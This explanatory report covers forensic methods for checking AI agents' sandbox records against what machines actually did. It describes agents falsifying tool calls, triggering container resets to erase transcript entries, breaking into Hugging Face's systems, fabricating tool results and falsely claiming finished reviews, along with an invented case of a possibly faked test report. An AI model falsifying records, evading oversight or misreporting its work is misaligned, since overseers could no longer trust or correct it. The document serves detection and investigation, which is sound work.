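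### Timestamps and clocks

Linux keeps several timestamps for each file. The *modification time* is when the content last changed, and programs can set it to any value. The *change time* also covers changes to the file's name, owner, permissions and other timestamps, and the kernel sets it from the system clock. If a file has a modification time in March and a change time this afternoon, something happened to the file this afternoon, and the March date may have been set then. Unpacking an archive has the same effect, because archives store the original dates.

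Vanini and colleagues describe several other signs of tampering. Some forgery tools write times in whole seconds, where the file system normally records fractions of a second. Some file systems place new files one after another on the disk, so a file with an old timestamp among new ones is suspicious. A *time anchor* is a record that contains one time from the machine's own clock and one from an outside source, such as a saved web page that includes the server's date. Vanini and colleagues treat a mismatch between the two times as a sign of tampering.

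Unusual timestamps in a sandbox can have innocent causes. Clocks drift, and a virtual machine that resumes from a snapshot may show an old time until its clock synchronises. Some archive formats store only whole seconds, so files extracted from them may have no fractional seconds in their timestamps. A date of 1 January 1970, where Unix systems start counting time, can be a sign of tampering, but often a program just never set a value.

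MITRE ATT&CK's *Cross-Platform Behavioral Detection of File Timestomping via Metadata Tampering* (2025) recommends comparing a file's timestamp with the time of the activity that touched it. Its example threshold for Windows is backdating by more than 90 days. That would catch malware disguised as an old system file but miss a two-minute shift, which is enough to make a test appear to have run after the edit it was meant to check.

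Lower thresholds cause more false alarms because ordinary software routinely sets timestamps. Elastic's *Timestomping using Touch Command*, a detection rule for security teams, contains a long list of exceptions for harmless activity, including container start-up and Go build tools. Each exception saves analysts some work, but the rule then misses any tampering that matches the exception.

Timestamps are more useful when the examiner can compare them with an older copy. In a dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart, examiners had to find out whether someone had altered a laboratory's databases. According to Vanini and colleagues, the examiners recovered earlier backups and compared them with the current version to find changed records. They also looked for records out of sequence and checked times inside the databases against those of the files on disk to detect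 backdating. The backups were probably the most valuable evidence because they showed what the records had contained before, while an odd timestamp shows only that something may have happened.

### Command history recovered from memory

Bash keeps the commands of an interactive session in memory and normally writes them to the history file when the session ends. An examiner who copies the machine's memory while the shell is still open can recover these commands and compare them with the file. The copy also includes the time of each command, even if Bash's settings leave times out of the file.

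During a session, it is normal for new commands to be in memory but not yet in the history file, but an older command missing from the file needs more attention. Bash loads the existing file when it starts, so if a command from last week is in memory but not in the file, it was probably removed from the file after the current session began. Someone may have deleted it, or Bash may have trimmed the file to its maximum length. A command that is in the file but not in memory could be fabricated or could come from a second shell that has since closed.

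The examiner can also compare the recovered shell history with other data from the same memory image, such as process start times. In *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020) asked students to forge memory images to show a network connection that never took place. Analysts exposed one forgery because the times in its shell history no longer matched the process start times. Other forgeries contained commands that appeared twice or in an order that made no sense.

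A machine's memory is lost when it stops, and many developers delete a sandbox as soon as the task ends. For agents, memory is therefore most useful when monitoring raises an alarm during a run and someone copies the memory before shutting the sandbox down. Even then, a shell that runs without a prompt has no list of past commands to recover.

### Two views of the same machine

Comparing memory with the disk is an example of *cross-view comparison*, in which an examiner gets the same facts from two sources and looks for disagreements. Wang, Beck and colleagues developed the method at Microsoft to detect malware that hides its own files (*Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster*, 2005). Such malware typically intercepts programs' queries to the operating system and removes certain names from the answers.

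GhostBuster lists the files on a Windows machine twice, first by requesting the list through Windows in the ordinary way and then by reading the Master File Table, the on-disk index that Windows uses. If a file appears only in the index, something is almost certainly hiding it. The tool does the same for running processes and for entries in the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings.

Malware with enough privileges could also interfere with the index scan, because both scans run on the infected machine. For a stronger check, the user restarts the machine from a clean CD, scans the disk from there and compares the result with the ordinary list. Wang and colleagues tried GhostBuster on 12 real hiding programs that used a variety of techniques, and it detected all of them. Comparing two views works only if the hiding affects one and not the other. One program had removed its process from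 the kernel list that GhostBuster was using as the truth, so the tool found it only in an advanced mode that read a different list.

Wang and colleagues contrast this with tools such as Tripwire, which compare a machine with an earlier snapshot of itself. Those tools can reveal malware that doesn't hide, but they also flag every legitimate update. Comparing two views of the same machine produces few false alarms, because ordinary programs rarely hide anything. On eight machines, the file scan from inside Windows produced no false alarms. The scan from the CD produced seven on one machine and at most two on each of the others, mostly from logs and temporary files that had changed between the two scans.

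When Wang and colleagues switched off an infected virtual machine and read its disk from the host, they got no false alarms, because nothing could change between the scans. Sandbox investigators can usually do the same.

Comparing the two scans can reveal hidden files, but not whether a file's contents are true. A test report with invented results looks the same in both scans. To detect the invented results, an examiner needs a separate record of how the report was produced.

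### An invented example

Suppose an agent assigned to repair a program reports at 14:10 that all 42 tests passed. Its executor keeps an interactive shell open but can also start programs directly. An audit rule records every program start. The examiner merges the shell history, the process log and a file listing from 14:10 into one table.

| Time | Shell history | Process log | File listing |
|---|---|---|---|
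| 14:02:05 | `cd /work` | | |
| 14:02:10 | `python3 build.py` | `python3 build.py`, started by the shell | |
| 14:02:48 | | | `app.zip` modified |
| 14:04:40 | | `python3 scratch.py`, started by the executor | |
| 14:04:41 | | | `results.txt` modified and changed; it reads "42 passed" |
| 14:05:31 | `./run_tests.sh > results.txt` | | |
| 14:06:02 | `cat results.txt` | `cat results.txt`, started by the shell | |

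The history lists a test run at 14:05:31, with its output going to `results.txt`. The process log has no such run, although it has the programs before and after it. The file's timestamps are also 50 seconds too early. The shell would have emptied `results.txt` before starting the script, which would have set both timestamps to 14:05:31 or later. The serial numbers of the audit records rise steadily with the times and have no gaps, so a lost record or a jump in the clock is an unlikely explanation.

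The command at 14:05:31 therefore did not produce the text in `results.txt`. If the agent's report relies on that run, the report is unsupported.

The line in the history may still be genuine. If the agent's account had no permission to write to `results.txt`, the shell would have failed to open the file and would not have started the script. The file would have stayed unchanged, and the history would still contain the line. All three records fit this explanation, so the examiner should check the file's owner and permissions next.

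The tests may still have run. `scratch.py` started a second before the file changed and may well have written it, but the audit rule doesn't cover file writes, so it can't confirm this. The script could have run the tests inside its own process, in which case "42 passed" is true, or it could have written those words without running the tests.

Two other oddities matter little. `scratch.py` has no line in the history because the executor started it, and `cd` has no process because the shell runs it without starting one. `scratch.py` is no longer in the file listing, which could mean an attempt to hide something or ordinary tidying. The examiner can try to recover the script from the disk or look for it in the transcript.

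The quickest way to check the agent's report is to run the tests again on a copy of the sandbox. If some fail, the report is probably false, regardless of how the text got into the file. If all pass, the repair works, and only the file's history remains in doubt. Neither result shows what the agent intended.

### How often analysts detect a forgery

In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) tested how well people can detect forged evidence on a disk. They gave graduate students a copy of a Linux disk and asked them to make it look as if someone had visited a website and downloaded pictures. Each student then received a random disk, either a classmate's forgery or an original on which the visit had really happened, and had to decide which it was. In a second round, the forgers could act only through a program that the researchers ran for them.

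Schneider, Wolf and Freiling repeated the experiment with memory images, first with students and then with teams of professionals in a contest at a forensics conference. In *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (2022), Schneider, Düsel and colleagues reversed the task and asked students to remove the traces of a real visit.

| Experiment | Forger's task | Analysts | Forgeries detected | Originals recognised |
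|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freiling and Hösch, round one | Add a website visit to a disk | Students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Freiling and Hösch, round two | The same, through a program | Students | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Schneider, Wolf and Freiling | Add a network connection to memory | Students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, contest | The same | Professionals | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
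| Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, first attempt | Remove a website visit from a disk | Students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, repeat | The same | Students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, contest | The same | Professionals | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

Across the experiments, analysts detected 83 per cent of the forgeries that added evidence and 69 per cent of those that removed it. This fits the idea that an invented event has to match many traces, while a deletion may leave few, but the design of the experiments could easily explain the difference. The instructions in the first removal experiment were so ambiguous that the researchers had to change them halfway through. In both contests, some teams guessed as time ran out. In the repeat with clearer instructions, students detected all but two of the removals.

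Students took an average of almost nine hours to forge evidence on a disk and more than fifteen to forge it in a memory image. In the first disk round, detecting a forgery always took less time than making it. The effort may lead human forgers to give up, but it offers less protection against an agent, which doesn't get tired. However, an agent usually has to act through commands on a running machine, much like the forgers in the second round. Freiling and Hösch found that this made consistent forgeries harder to produce, and Hösch adds in his talk *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?* that it also made the analysts' job easier.

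One student in the experiments spent a long time on an original disk and wrongly concluded that it was a forgery, because log entries showed that someone or something had switched off time synchronisation. Hösch says that the researchers never found out why the entries were there, but tampering was not the cause. He commented that "if you search long enough, you will find something that's hard to explain". Another disk's log files were missing, so its analyst easily saw that someone had tampered with it, but took longer than anyone else to prove it.

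Schneider, Düsel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to having told participants to look for "inconsistencies" without defining the term. A missing file, for example, can be a sign of tampering or of automatic clean-up. An examiner of sandboxes can reduce this uncertainty by running the same harmless task several times in an identical sandbox and noting which oddities still appear. Similarly, one of the winning teams in the second contest tried to recreate the disk before the event for comparison.

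All the participants also knew that they were looking for forgeries, and about half of what they saw was forged. The proportion is likely to be far lower in real investigations. Suppose an examiner performs as well as the professionals did on memory images, and that 100 of 10,000 sandbox records are false. The examiner would detect about 82 of the false records but also flag about 860 genuine ones, so roughly eleven in twelve flagged records would be genuine. Consistency checks at this level of accuracy can help investigators decide where to look, but a flag alone is weak evidence against an agent.

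### The false clues in Olympic Destroyer

Professionals have also been misled outside contests. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky at first attributed it to Lazarus, a hacking group that many governments and companies link to North Korea.

The main clue linking the malware to Lazarus was a *Rich header*, a block of data that Microsoft's development tools add to a Windows program and that reflects which tools built it. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, reports that the component that wiped files had exactly the same header as earlier malware from Bluenoroff, a part of Lazarus. The wiping code was also similar. Both versions overwrote a file with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes, but only Bluenoroff's then renamed and deleted the file. Kaspersky considered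 the similar code a weak link and the identical header a much more interesting one.

According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, researchers began to have doubts when they visited a compromised site in South Korea and found that the motive and some of the methods did not fit Lazarus. They went back to the header and checked each of its features by hand against the code. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* credits Kaspersky researcher Igor Soumenkov with noticing that the header did not match the program that contained it. Kaspersky concluded that the malware's makers had copied the header from a Bluenoroff sample. A second version of the wiper, uploaded to a malware-scanning service from France on 9 February, supported this conclusion.

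Like a forged line in a shell history, the header did not match the traces that a real build would have left. The analysts could have found the contradiction on the first day, since the header and the code were in the same file, but they looked for it only after the other evidence had made them doubt their answer. When several agents share a sandbox, investigators should likewise check the agent's name on a script against the process records before relying on that name.

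The false header showed that the attackers had access to a Bluenoroff sample and wanted their program to resemble it, but this was not enough to identify them, or quite enough to clear Lazarus. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found the technical clues contradictory and warned against attributing an attack from software alone. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, the British government publicly blamed Russia in a statement that CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites.

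## Comparing an agent's transcript with what the machine did

An examiner would probably open the agent's transcript to find out what `scratch.py` did in the invented example, because it is the only record likely to hold both the script's text and the agent's reason for writing it. But the transcript also needs checking, because it contains what the model requested and what the executor returned, and either can differ from what ran.

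A transcript can record an agent's request accurately and still omit most of what happened, because a call to run a script gets one entry whatever the script goes on to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a monitor inside the application, which records that a script ran successfully, with a monitor on the operating system, which records a shell writing to a file. Neither record is enough to tell whether the write belonged to the task. *Agent-Warden* (2026) lists scripts created during the run, direct system calls and background child processes as activity that an application's own trace can miss.

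A returned result can also be false. METR found at least one false result in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it read. In one case, an agent tested a falsification method with a command that should have created a file. The transcript shows output for the command, but the file never existed. Such an entry can look ordinary until someone checks the file system.

### From tool call to effect

The examiner first pairs each tool call in the transcript with its result by their shared identifier, which reveals any unmatched calls or results. In OpenClaw, the examiner can use the same identifier to find the start and end times in the runtime log, which give the interval in which the command should have run.

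Kernel and network records don't contain these identifiers, so the examiner has to infer which records belong to the call. AgentSight, a monitoring tool built by Zheng and colleagues, uses three signals. *Process lineage* traces each process back to the agent that started it. *Closeness in time* links events to a model's response if they follow it within a set window, between 100 and 500 milliseconds long. *Argument matching* checks whether file names, web addresses or commands from the response appear in later system calls.

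Some links that one signal misses can be found with another. A background process may act hours after the call that started it, for example, but its lineage still leads back to the agent. In one test, Zheng and colleagues hid instructions in a web page that led an agent to send a list of the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, which covered the attack from the web page to the transfer. The tool slowed the agent by an average of 2.9 per cent. Zheng and colleagues give no error rate for the links, so an inferred link is better used as a lead than as proof.

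*AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a tool that removes this guesswork. The kernel numbers each new prompt and attaches that number to the tool calls and system actions that follow. But someone has to install the tool before the run. Otherwise, an examiner has only timestamps, parent processes and arguments to work with.

Next, the examiner lists the effects each call should have had and looks for them. Installing a package should open a network connection and add files, and editing a file should change its content and modification time, but a search may leave no trace. The examiner then looks for a call that explains each changed file, new process and connection. This second check is needed because working only from the transcript would never reveal an action that the transcript omits.

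Doing all this by hand is rarely practical. The 45 real coding sessions in *Soei* (2026) contain 20,577 tool executions, or about 457 per session. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes automating the comparison. In its design, three recorders log tool requests, shell commands and file changes, and the logs are kept in a directory that the agent can read but not modify. After the session, a script checks whether every logged call appears in the agent's own account and vice versa, and whether the tool names and inputs agree.

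Checking inputs can catch errors that the other checks miss. An agent in Vispute and Kadam's deployment reported searching the Montreal region of a cloud service, but its request specified Ashburn. Both records listed the call under the same tool name, so the error showed only in the input.

The script condenses its findings into a score between 0 and 1, which could hide a serious omission. An agent that accurately reported 99 harmless calls but concealed one harmful call would probably score close to 1. Vispute and Kadam also treat unmatched entries as signs of hidden or fabricated actions, which is too strong a conclusion because many have ordinary causes. They report little testing of the design so far.

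### Four possible outcomes

Each comparison of a call with the machine's records ends in one of four ways.

| Outcome | What the examiner finds | Possible innocent cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | The call, its runtime events and its effects agree | | Whether the effect concerns the right file, version or destination |
| Recorded without effect | The transcript has a call and a result, but the machine has no trace of them | The command only read data, the audit rules did not cover it, or a later step deleted its product | Audit coverage; later deletions; an older disk image |
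| Effect without record | A file, process or connection has no call that explains it | A build tool started it, a user made the change, or the call is in another session's transcript | The parent process; other session files |
| Conflicting | Both records contain the event but disagree about its input, output, exit code or time | The clocks differ, the harness shortened the output, or the examiner paired the wrong entries | The original request; the exit code |

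A conflict between the transcript and the machine's record is usually the strongest evidence that something is wrong, because once the examiner has ruled out innocent causes, one of the two must be false. For example, exit codes exposed Dai and colleagues' disguised test failures. A missing trace is weaker evidence, because the recorder may not have covered that activity.

A match between the transcript and the runtime log is weak evidence that a result is true, because the harness writes both. A kernel record or a file recovered from the disk is a better check on the transcript.

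### What the OpenClaw study adds

An examiner can predict a call's effects only after learning where the software normally leaves its traces. Gruber and Hilgert worked this out for OpenClaw by comparing disk images. They read the source code to learn where the program might store data, then installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and saved an image of the disk after each action they carried out with the agent. Software compared each image with the previous one and listed every created, deleted, renamed or modified file, along with any file whose timestamps had changed. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and checked their contents against the known inputs.

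This method ties each trace to a known action, but Gruber and Hilgert left out memory and network traffic, and the comparison could easily miss a file created and deleted between two images. OpenClaw also changes quickly, so an examiner should repeat the exercise on the version involved in the incident.

An agent's traces can be grouped into five *planes*. *Reasoning and cognition* covers the model's stated reasoning. *Identity and configuration* covers the settings and permissions that determine what the agent could do. *Knowledge and recall* covers what the agent stored in its memory files, and *communication* covers its exchanges with users. *Actions and effects* covers tool calls, scheduled jobs and their results.

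The planes are useful as a checklist because evidence from one can test evidence from another. For example, if the runtime log lists the tools available to the model, a call to any other tool needs an explanation. The session transcript contributes to all five planes, so losing it damages every kind of evidence.

Gruber and Hilgert also sorted the traces that earlier studies had reported for AutoGen and for ChatGPT's mobile app, and every trace fitted one of the planes. The reasoning and action planes were empty for AutoGen, partly because the earlier researchers had not considered reasoning traces or structured action records as evidence. A plane may therefore be empty only because nobody looked for those traces.

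The study's main sign of tampering is a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the session transcript. The examiner should first search the other session files, because OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs and subagents in their own sessions, and the call may be recorded there. A bigger problem is that OpenClaw deletes day-old log files when its logger starts, so an examiner who restarts the program on the original machine may destroy the evidence. Comparing the log with the transcript also won't reveal a call that someone removed from both.

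An examiner can also use the transcript to check files on the disk. The transcript often includes the text that the agent wrote to a file or read from it, so the examiner can rebuild an earlier version of the file. If the current version differs, something changed it outside the agent's recorded tool calls, though this may just have been a user editing the file by hand.

Investigators can also compare the transcript with the model provider's records. OpenClaw's transcript gives the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and the cost of each response. *FALC* (2026) notes that providers typically keep usage and billing records, which may be the only evidence available when investigators cannot reach the model. If the provider billed for more than the transcript shows, the transcript may be missing some exchanges, or another program may have used the same account.

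OpenClaw can also leave different traces for the same request, which complicates the comparison. This variation persisted even when Gruber and Hilgert fixed every setting they controlled. They give three reasons for it: the model chooses its words partly at random, the harness assembles a slightly different context each time, and outside services return different responses. A reference run can therefore show where traces usually appear, but not which ones a particular run left, so the transcript should be compared with the machine's records from the same run.

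### How METR tested its transcripts

METR used the message board as an outside record to check how much of the agents' activity its roughly 1,300 transcripts contained. It drew 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding messages that were pieces of files, and had a language model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The model found the exact tool call for 93 messages. For six others, it found only the agent that had probably written the message, or a script that agent had started. It could not trace the remaining message.

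METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90 per cent of it. Finding 93 of the 100 sampled messages in the transcripts is consistent with a true share of about 86 to 97 per cent. Because the sample contained only messages, the transcripts' coverage of what agents did silently in their own sandboxes could be better or worse.

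An earlier round of the same test went much worse, and the result changed the investigation. On its second visit to OpenAI, METR had only the first 285 or so transcripts and could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack to their authors. OpenAI later found six of the 15, repeated the test on about 300 such messages, and estimated that the dataset held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a broader set of nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR learned only during this last visit that agents had successfully falsified tool calls.

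### What container resets removed

Some activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had reset. A reset wiped the latest part of an agent's transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier point, but its messages stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages had lost their transcript record this way. The same agent had written both, and it later remarked in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending. In the terms used above, these messages are effects without a record, but a reset can produce them without any tampering.

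METR estimated by a separate method that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. Its initial calculation gave 7.5 per cent of their running time, which METR considers too high as a measure of activity. OpenAI redacted METR's reasons for this view and the number of resets, so outsiders cannot check the adjustment.

The losses were also uneven. Resets came in waves, one late on 9 July and two larger ones around midnight on 10 July, so an investigator interested in one of those nights could be missing far more than the average 4 per cent. Some agents had set up automatic status messages to the board, and a break in those messages helped to show when a reset had happened. Any regular signal sent out of the container can help an investigator in the same way.

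Other transcripts end too soon. Three of the sampled messages appeared between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after the transcript of the agent that probably wrote them had ended. The latest of the three came from a background process, so the container was still running. METR thinks the agent was probably still running too, and that the end of its transcript is missing.

Some of the agents' failed attempts to remove transcript entries relied on deliberately triggering resets. METR acknowledges that a successful attempt of this kind could have erased the evidence of it. METR also found weak circumstantial evidence that experiments with falsified tool calls had caused some resets. A gap after a reset can therefore result from an agent's misconduct, but most agents in a wave of resets probably did nothing to cause it.

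### Reconstructing when each action happened

METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover them with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running the `date` command or receiving a web response with a current date. It used these moments as fixed points and assumed the messages between them were evenly spaced in time.

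METR tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours, about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating is easy. METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were right within a few seconds for the ten actions that were fixed points, and within a few minutes for the ten that lay between fixed points.

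That is accurate enough to order the main events of a week, but far too coarse to match a tool call to a process by time, as AgentSight does with a window of half a second or less. Occasional large errors can also distort the account of what happened. METR's classifier appeared to find a falsified tool call from before the message board existed. METR now thinks that either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the call was genuine.

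### False reports of finished work

An agent usually ends a task with a report to its user. An examiner can check this report against the transcript, much as they would check the transcript against what the machine did. If the agent reports reading a file that it never opened, the transcript should contain no matching action.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to state what they had covered. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full. A program then searched the tool results for lines that occurred in only one file, and counted a file as opened if at least one of its unique lines appeared there.

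Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs, did not mention the unopened files in 27.5 per cent, and disclosed them in 19.6 per cent. The share of incomplete runs in which the agent did not disclose the unopened files ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

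Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files to see what the unread material concealed.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files unopened without mentioning it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files unopened and said so | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

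The agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest, a warning users don't get when an agent falsely claims a full review.

Letting agents delegate did not solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, more runs covered every file. But in the runs that still missed files, 83 to 100 per cent of the final reports were misleading, depending on the model. When an agent uses subagents, an examiner also has to collect their transcripts, or files that a subagent read will look unread.

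These rates apply to demanding reviews that the researchers designed to bring out the behaviour, so they are little evidence of how often agents misreport ordinary tasks. A language model judged what each report claimed, although the count of opened files did not depend on its judgments. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work, but they did not test this. They defined a false claim without reference to intent, so the result holds whether the agent meant to deceive or lost track of what it had read.

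*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the records behind them. The reports were randomly sampled from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and 162 of them (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported.

Many false claims in these cases accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The upload succeeded, but it went to a different copy of the project than the user had asked for. Another agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy." The health check was real, but it applied to the previous version. A quick comparison would have classed both claims as matched, because the upload and the health check appear in the records. The examiner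 has to compare the destination and the version, as well as the event, to catch these errors.

A third agent filtered a code checker's output down to the line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The transcript accurately recorded the filtered output, but the filter had removed the lines that would have shown whether the code was clean.

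Examiners also have to decide how much confirmation to require. One report included the claim that an installation had created a file, although the agent never looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the file had been absent before and the installation normally creates it. That seems reasonable for a routine claim. If the file is important to an investigation, the examiner can look for it on the disk.

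### Invented tool results

Agents also report results that their tools never returned. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) identifies the clearest cases by counting a final answer as fabricated if it asserts a result from a tool but the logs contain no tool output. This rule excludes refusals and statements of what the agent intends to do.

Other cases begin with a tool call that fails without reporting an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool returns no usable value. In 14.1 per cent of trials with instructions like those of a deployed product, the main model asserted a value that the tool had not returned. This never happened when the tool reported a time-out or a server error, but the rate was 45.3 per cent when the tool reported success but had withheld the value for lack of permission. Telling the model to verify the tool's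 output reduced the overall rate to between 4.5 and 6.5 per cent, depending on the wording. An examiner short of time should therefore start with calls that have a success status and an empty or damaged result.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software running the tools issue a signed receipt for every call. If an agent cites a call that has no receipt, the agent invented the call. If the agent claims five results but the receipt records three, the claim conflicts with the receipt. A receipt that the agent never mentions could point to a concealed action, but it is weaker evidence than the other two signs because agents leave most routine calls out of their final reports.

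*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that a program could detect fabrications that left a trace in the tool's output, but missed most of those based on truncated data. If a database returns only the first part of a table without marking it as partial, an agent may report a total that agrees with everything in its transcript but is wrong for the full table. To find the error, the examiner has to go back to the database and count the rows.

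## Separating decoys and by-products from the actions that mattered

A log can mislead even when its entries are true, either because irrelevant activity makes the important actions hard to find or because an agent's by-products look like part of an attack. Hugging Face had both problems after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which failed. The agents had also left behind code from the benchmark they were trying to solve, and some of it looked like malware.

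To work out which entries in such a log mattered, an investigator has to either learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, or start from known damage and trace it back to its causes.

### Learning what normal runs look like

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled a program's normal behaviour by the order of its system calls, ignoring details such as file names. For each call, their software recorded which calls came next, which came two places later, and so on up to a small limit. It then counted how many such pairs of calls in a new run had never occurred in the normal runs.

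Suppose a program normally makes the calls open, read, close, open, read, write, close, and the limit is two places. In a new run it makes the calls open, read, connect, write, close, where connect opens a network connection. Five of the new run's seven pairs are unfamiliar. Four involve connect, and the fifth is a read with a write two places later.

Forrest and colleagues built a profile of sendmail, a mail-delivery program, from just over a hundred test messages. Their method detected several known break-ins to sendmail and to lpr, a printing program. It also flagged errors such as mail caught in a forwarding loop, because an unfamiliar sequence shows only that the program did something new.

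Unlike a mail server, which does much the same job all day, an agent may compile a program and then edit photographs, so a profile of everything it does would probably either flag most new tasks or be too loose to flag much. Profiles of single programs inside the sandbox should work better. The executor, for example, does the same few things on every call, so it deserves attention if it starts writing files in a new place, whatever the agent's task.

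Activity shaped to look normal lowers the accuracy of detectors that learn from examples. Defenders argue that the harmful step still has to happen. If an agent sends a password file to an outside server, the machine reads the file and opens a connection, however ordinary the surrounding steps look, and an investigator can start from those two events.

### Tracing backwards from a known effect

A *provenance graph* links processes, files and connections to the things they caused or influenced. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) describes BackTracker, a tool that starts from one suspicious file or process and follows these links back in time.

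Suppose a monitor reports that a sandbox sent a password file to an unknown server at 15:00. The examiner follows the graph back from the process that made the connection to the script it was running, then to the program that downloaded the script, and then to the tool call that started the download. If the agent also ran 4,000 tests that hour, they drop out of the graph unless something they wrote reached the script or the process. The examiner can also rule out later events, since a file change at 15:10 can't have influenced a connection made at 15:00.

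King and Chen tested the tool on machines they had set up for attackers to break into. In each case it identified the entry point and the steps from there to the place where they had noticed the intrusion. They filtered out files that many programs read or write, such as the list of logged-in users, because these link almost everything together. The filtered graphs had only a few dozen items each. Logging slowed the machine by 9 per cent and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data a day under a heavy workload.

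Fixed filters can remove something important. *Back-Propagating System Dependency Impact for Attack Investigation* (Fang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes DepImpact, a tool that gives each link a weight instead. A link gets more weight if, for instance, it carried a similar amount of data to the known effect or happened close to it in time. The tool uses the weights to find the most likely entry points, then keeps the part of the graph between them and the effect. In tests on real and staged attacks, it cut graphs of about a million links to about 234. The weights only estimate relevance, so an examiner should keep the full graph.

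Agents make this kind of tracing harder. The model reads the result of each call before choosing the next one, so in principle every action depends on everything the agent has seen so far. A graph that treats the harness as a single process would link the 15:00 upload to all 4,000 tests, because the harness handled their output too. Researchers call this problem *dependency explosion*. Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013) reduced it for ordinary long-running programs by dividing each program's work into units, such as handling one request. AgentLoupe's numbered prompts divide an agent's work in a similar way. But an examiner can't tell from any numbering which earlier result led the model to its decision. That requires the reasoning in the transcript, which is incomplete.

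Trimming the graph also removes evidence of intent. Fifty failed attempts to open a password file may have contributed nothing to a theft that succeeded by another route, but they help an investigator work out what the agent was trying to get.

### Why most alerts are false

Tracing often starts from an alert. When attacks are rare, most alerts are false, for the same reason that most flagged records were genuine in the earlier forgery example. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a system that produces a million records a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. Even a detector that catches all 20 can flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alerts are to be real.

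Suppose a sandbox produces 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector flags 99 per cent of the harmful events and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Few detectors are that accurate, but even this one raises about 1,000 false alerts alongside 99 real ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alerts are real. If decoys trigger another 5,000 false alerts, the share of real alerts falls to about 1.6 per cent.

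| Situation | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false alarms, no decoys | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.1% false alarms, 5,000 decoy alerts | 99 | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% false alarms, no decoys | 99 | 100 | 49.7% |
| 0.01% false alarms, 5,000 decoy alerts | 99 | 5,100 | 1.9% |

At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 92 hours to check them all without the decoys and 508 hours with them. A tenfold cut in false alarms from ordinary activity helps greatly in a log without decoys, but it makes almost no difference once decoys supply most of the alerts. This holds whether the agent meant the extra activity to distract anyone or was just trying things that failed.

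Combining signals can reduce false alarms. If two detectors with the original rates had independent errors, an alarm that required both would catch 98 of the 100 harmful events and flag only about one harmless event. Real detectors are rarely independent, though, and a decoy that sets off one may well set off the other.

Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019) built NoDoze, which helps to rank alerts by scoring how unusual the chain of events around each one is. A program that downloads a file may be routine if an update tool started it, but not if a document viewer did. In a trial at a company, NoDoze reduced false alarms by 84 per cent. That workplace had fairly regular habits, whereas a sandbox whose agent gets a new task every hour has less history to compare new events with.

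### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

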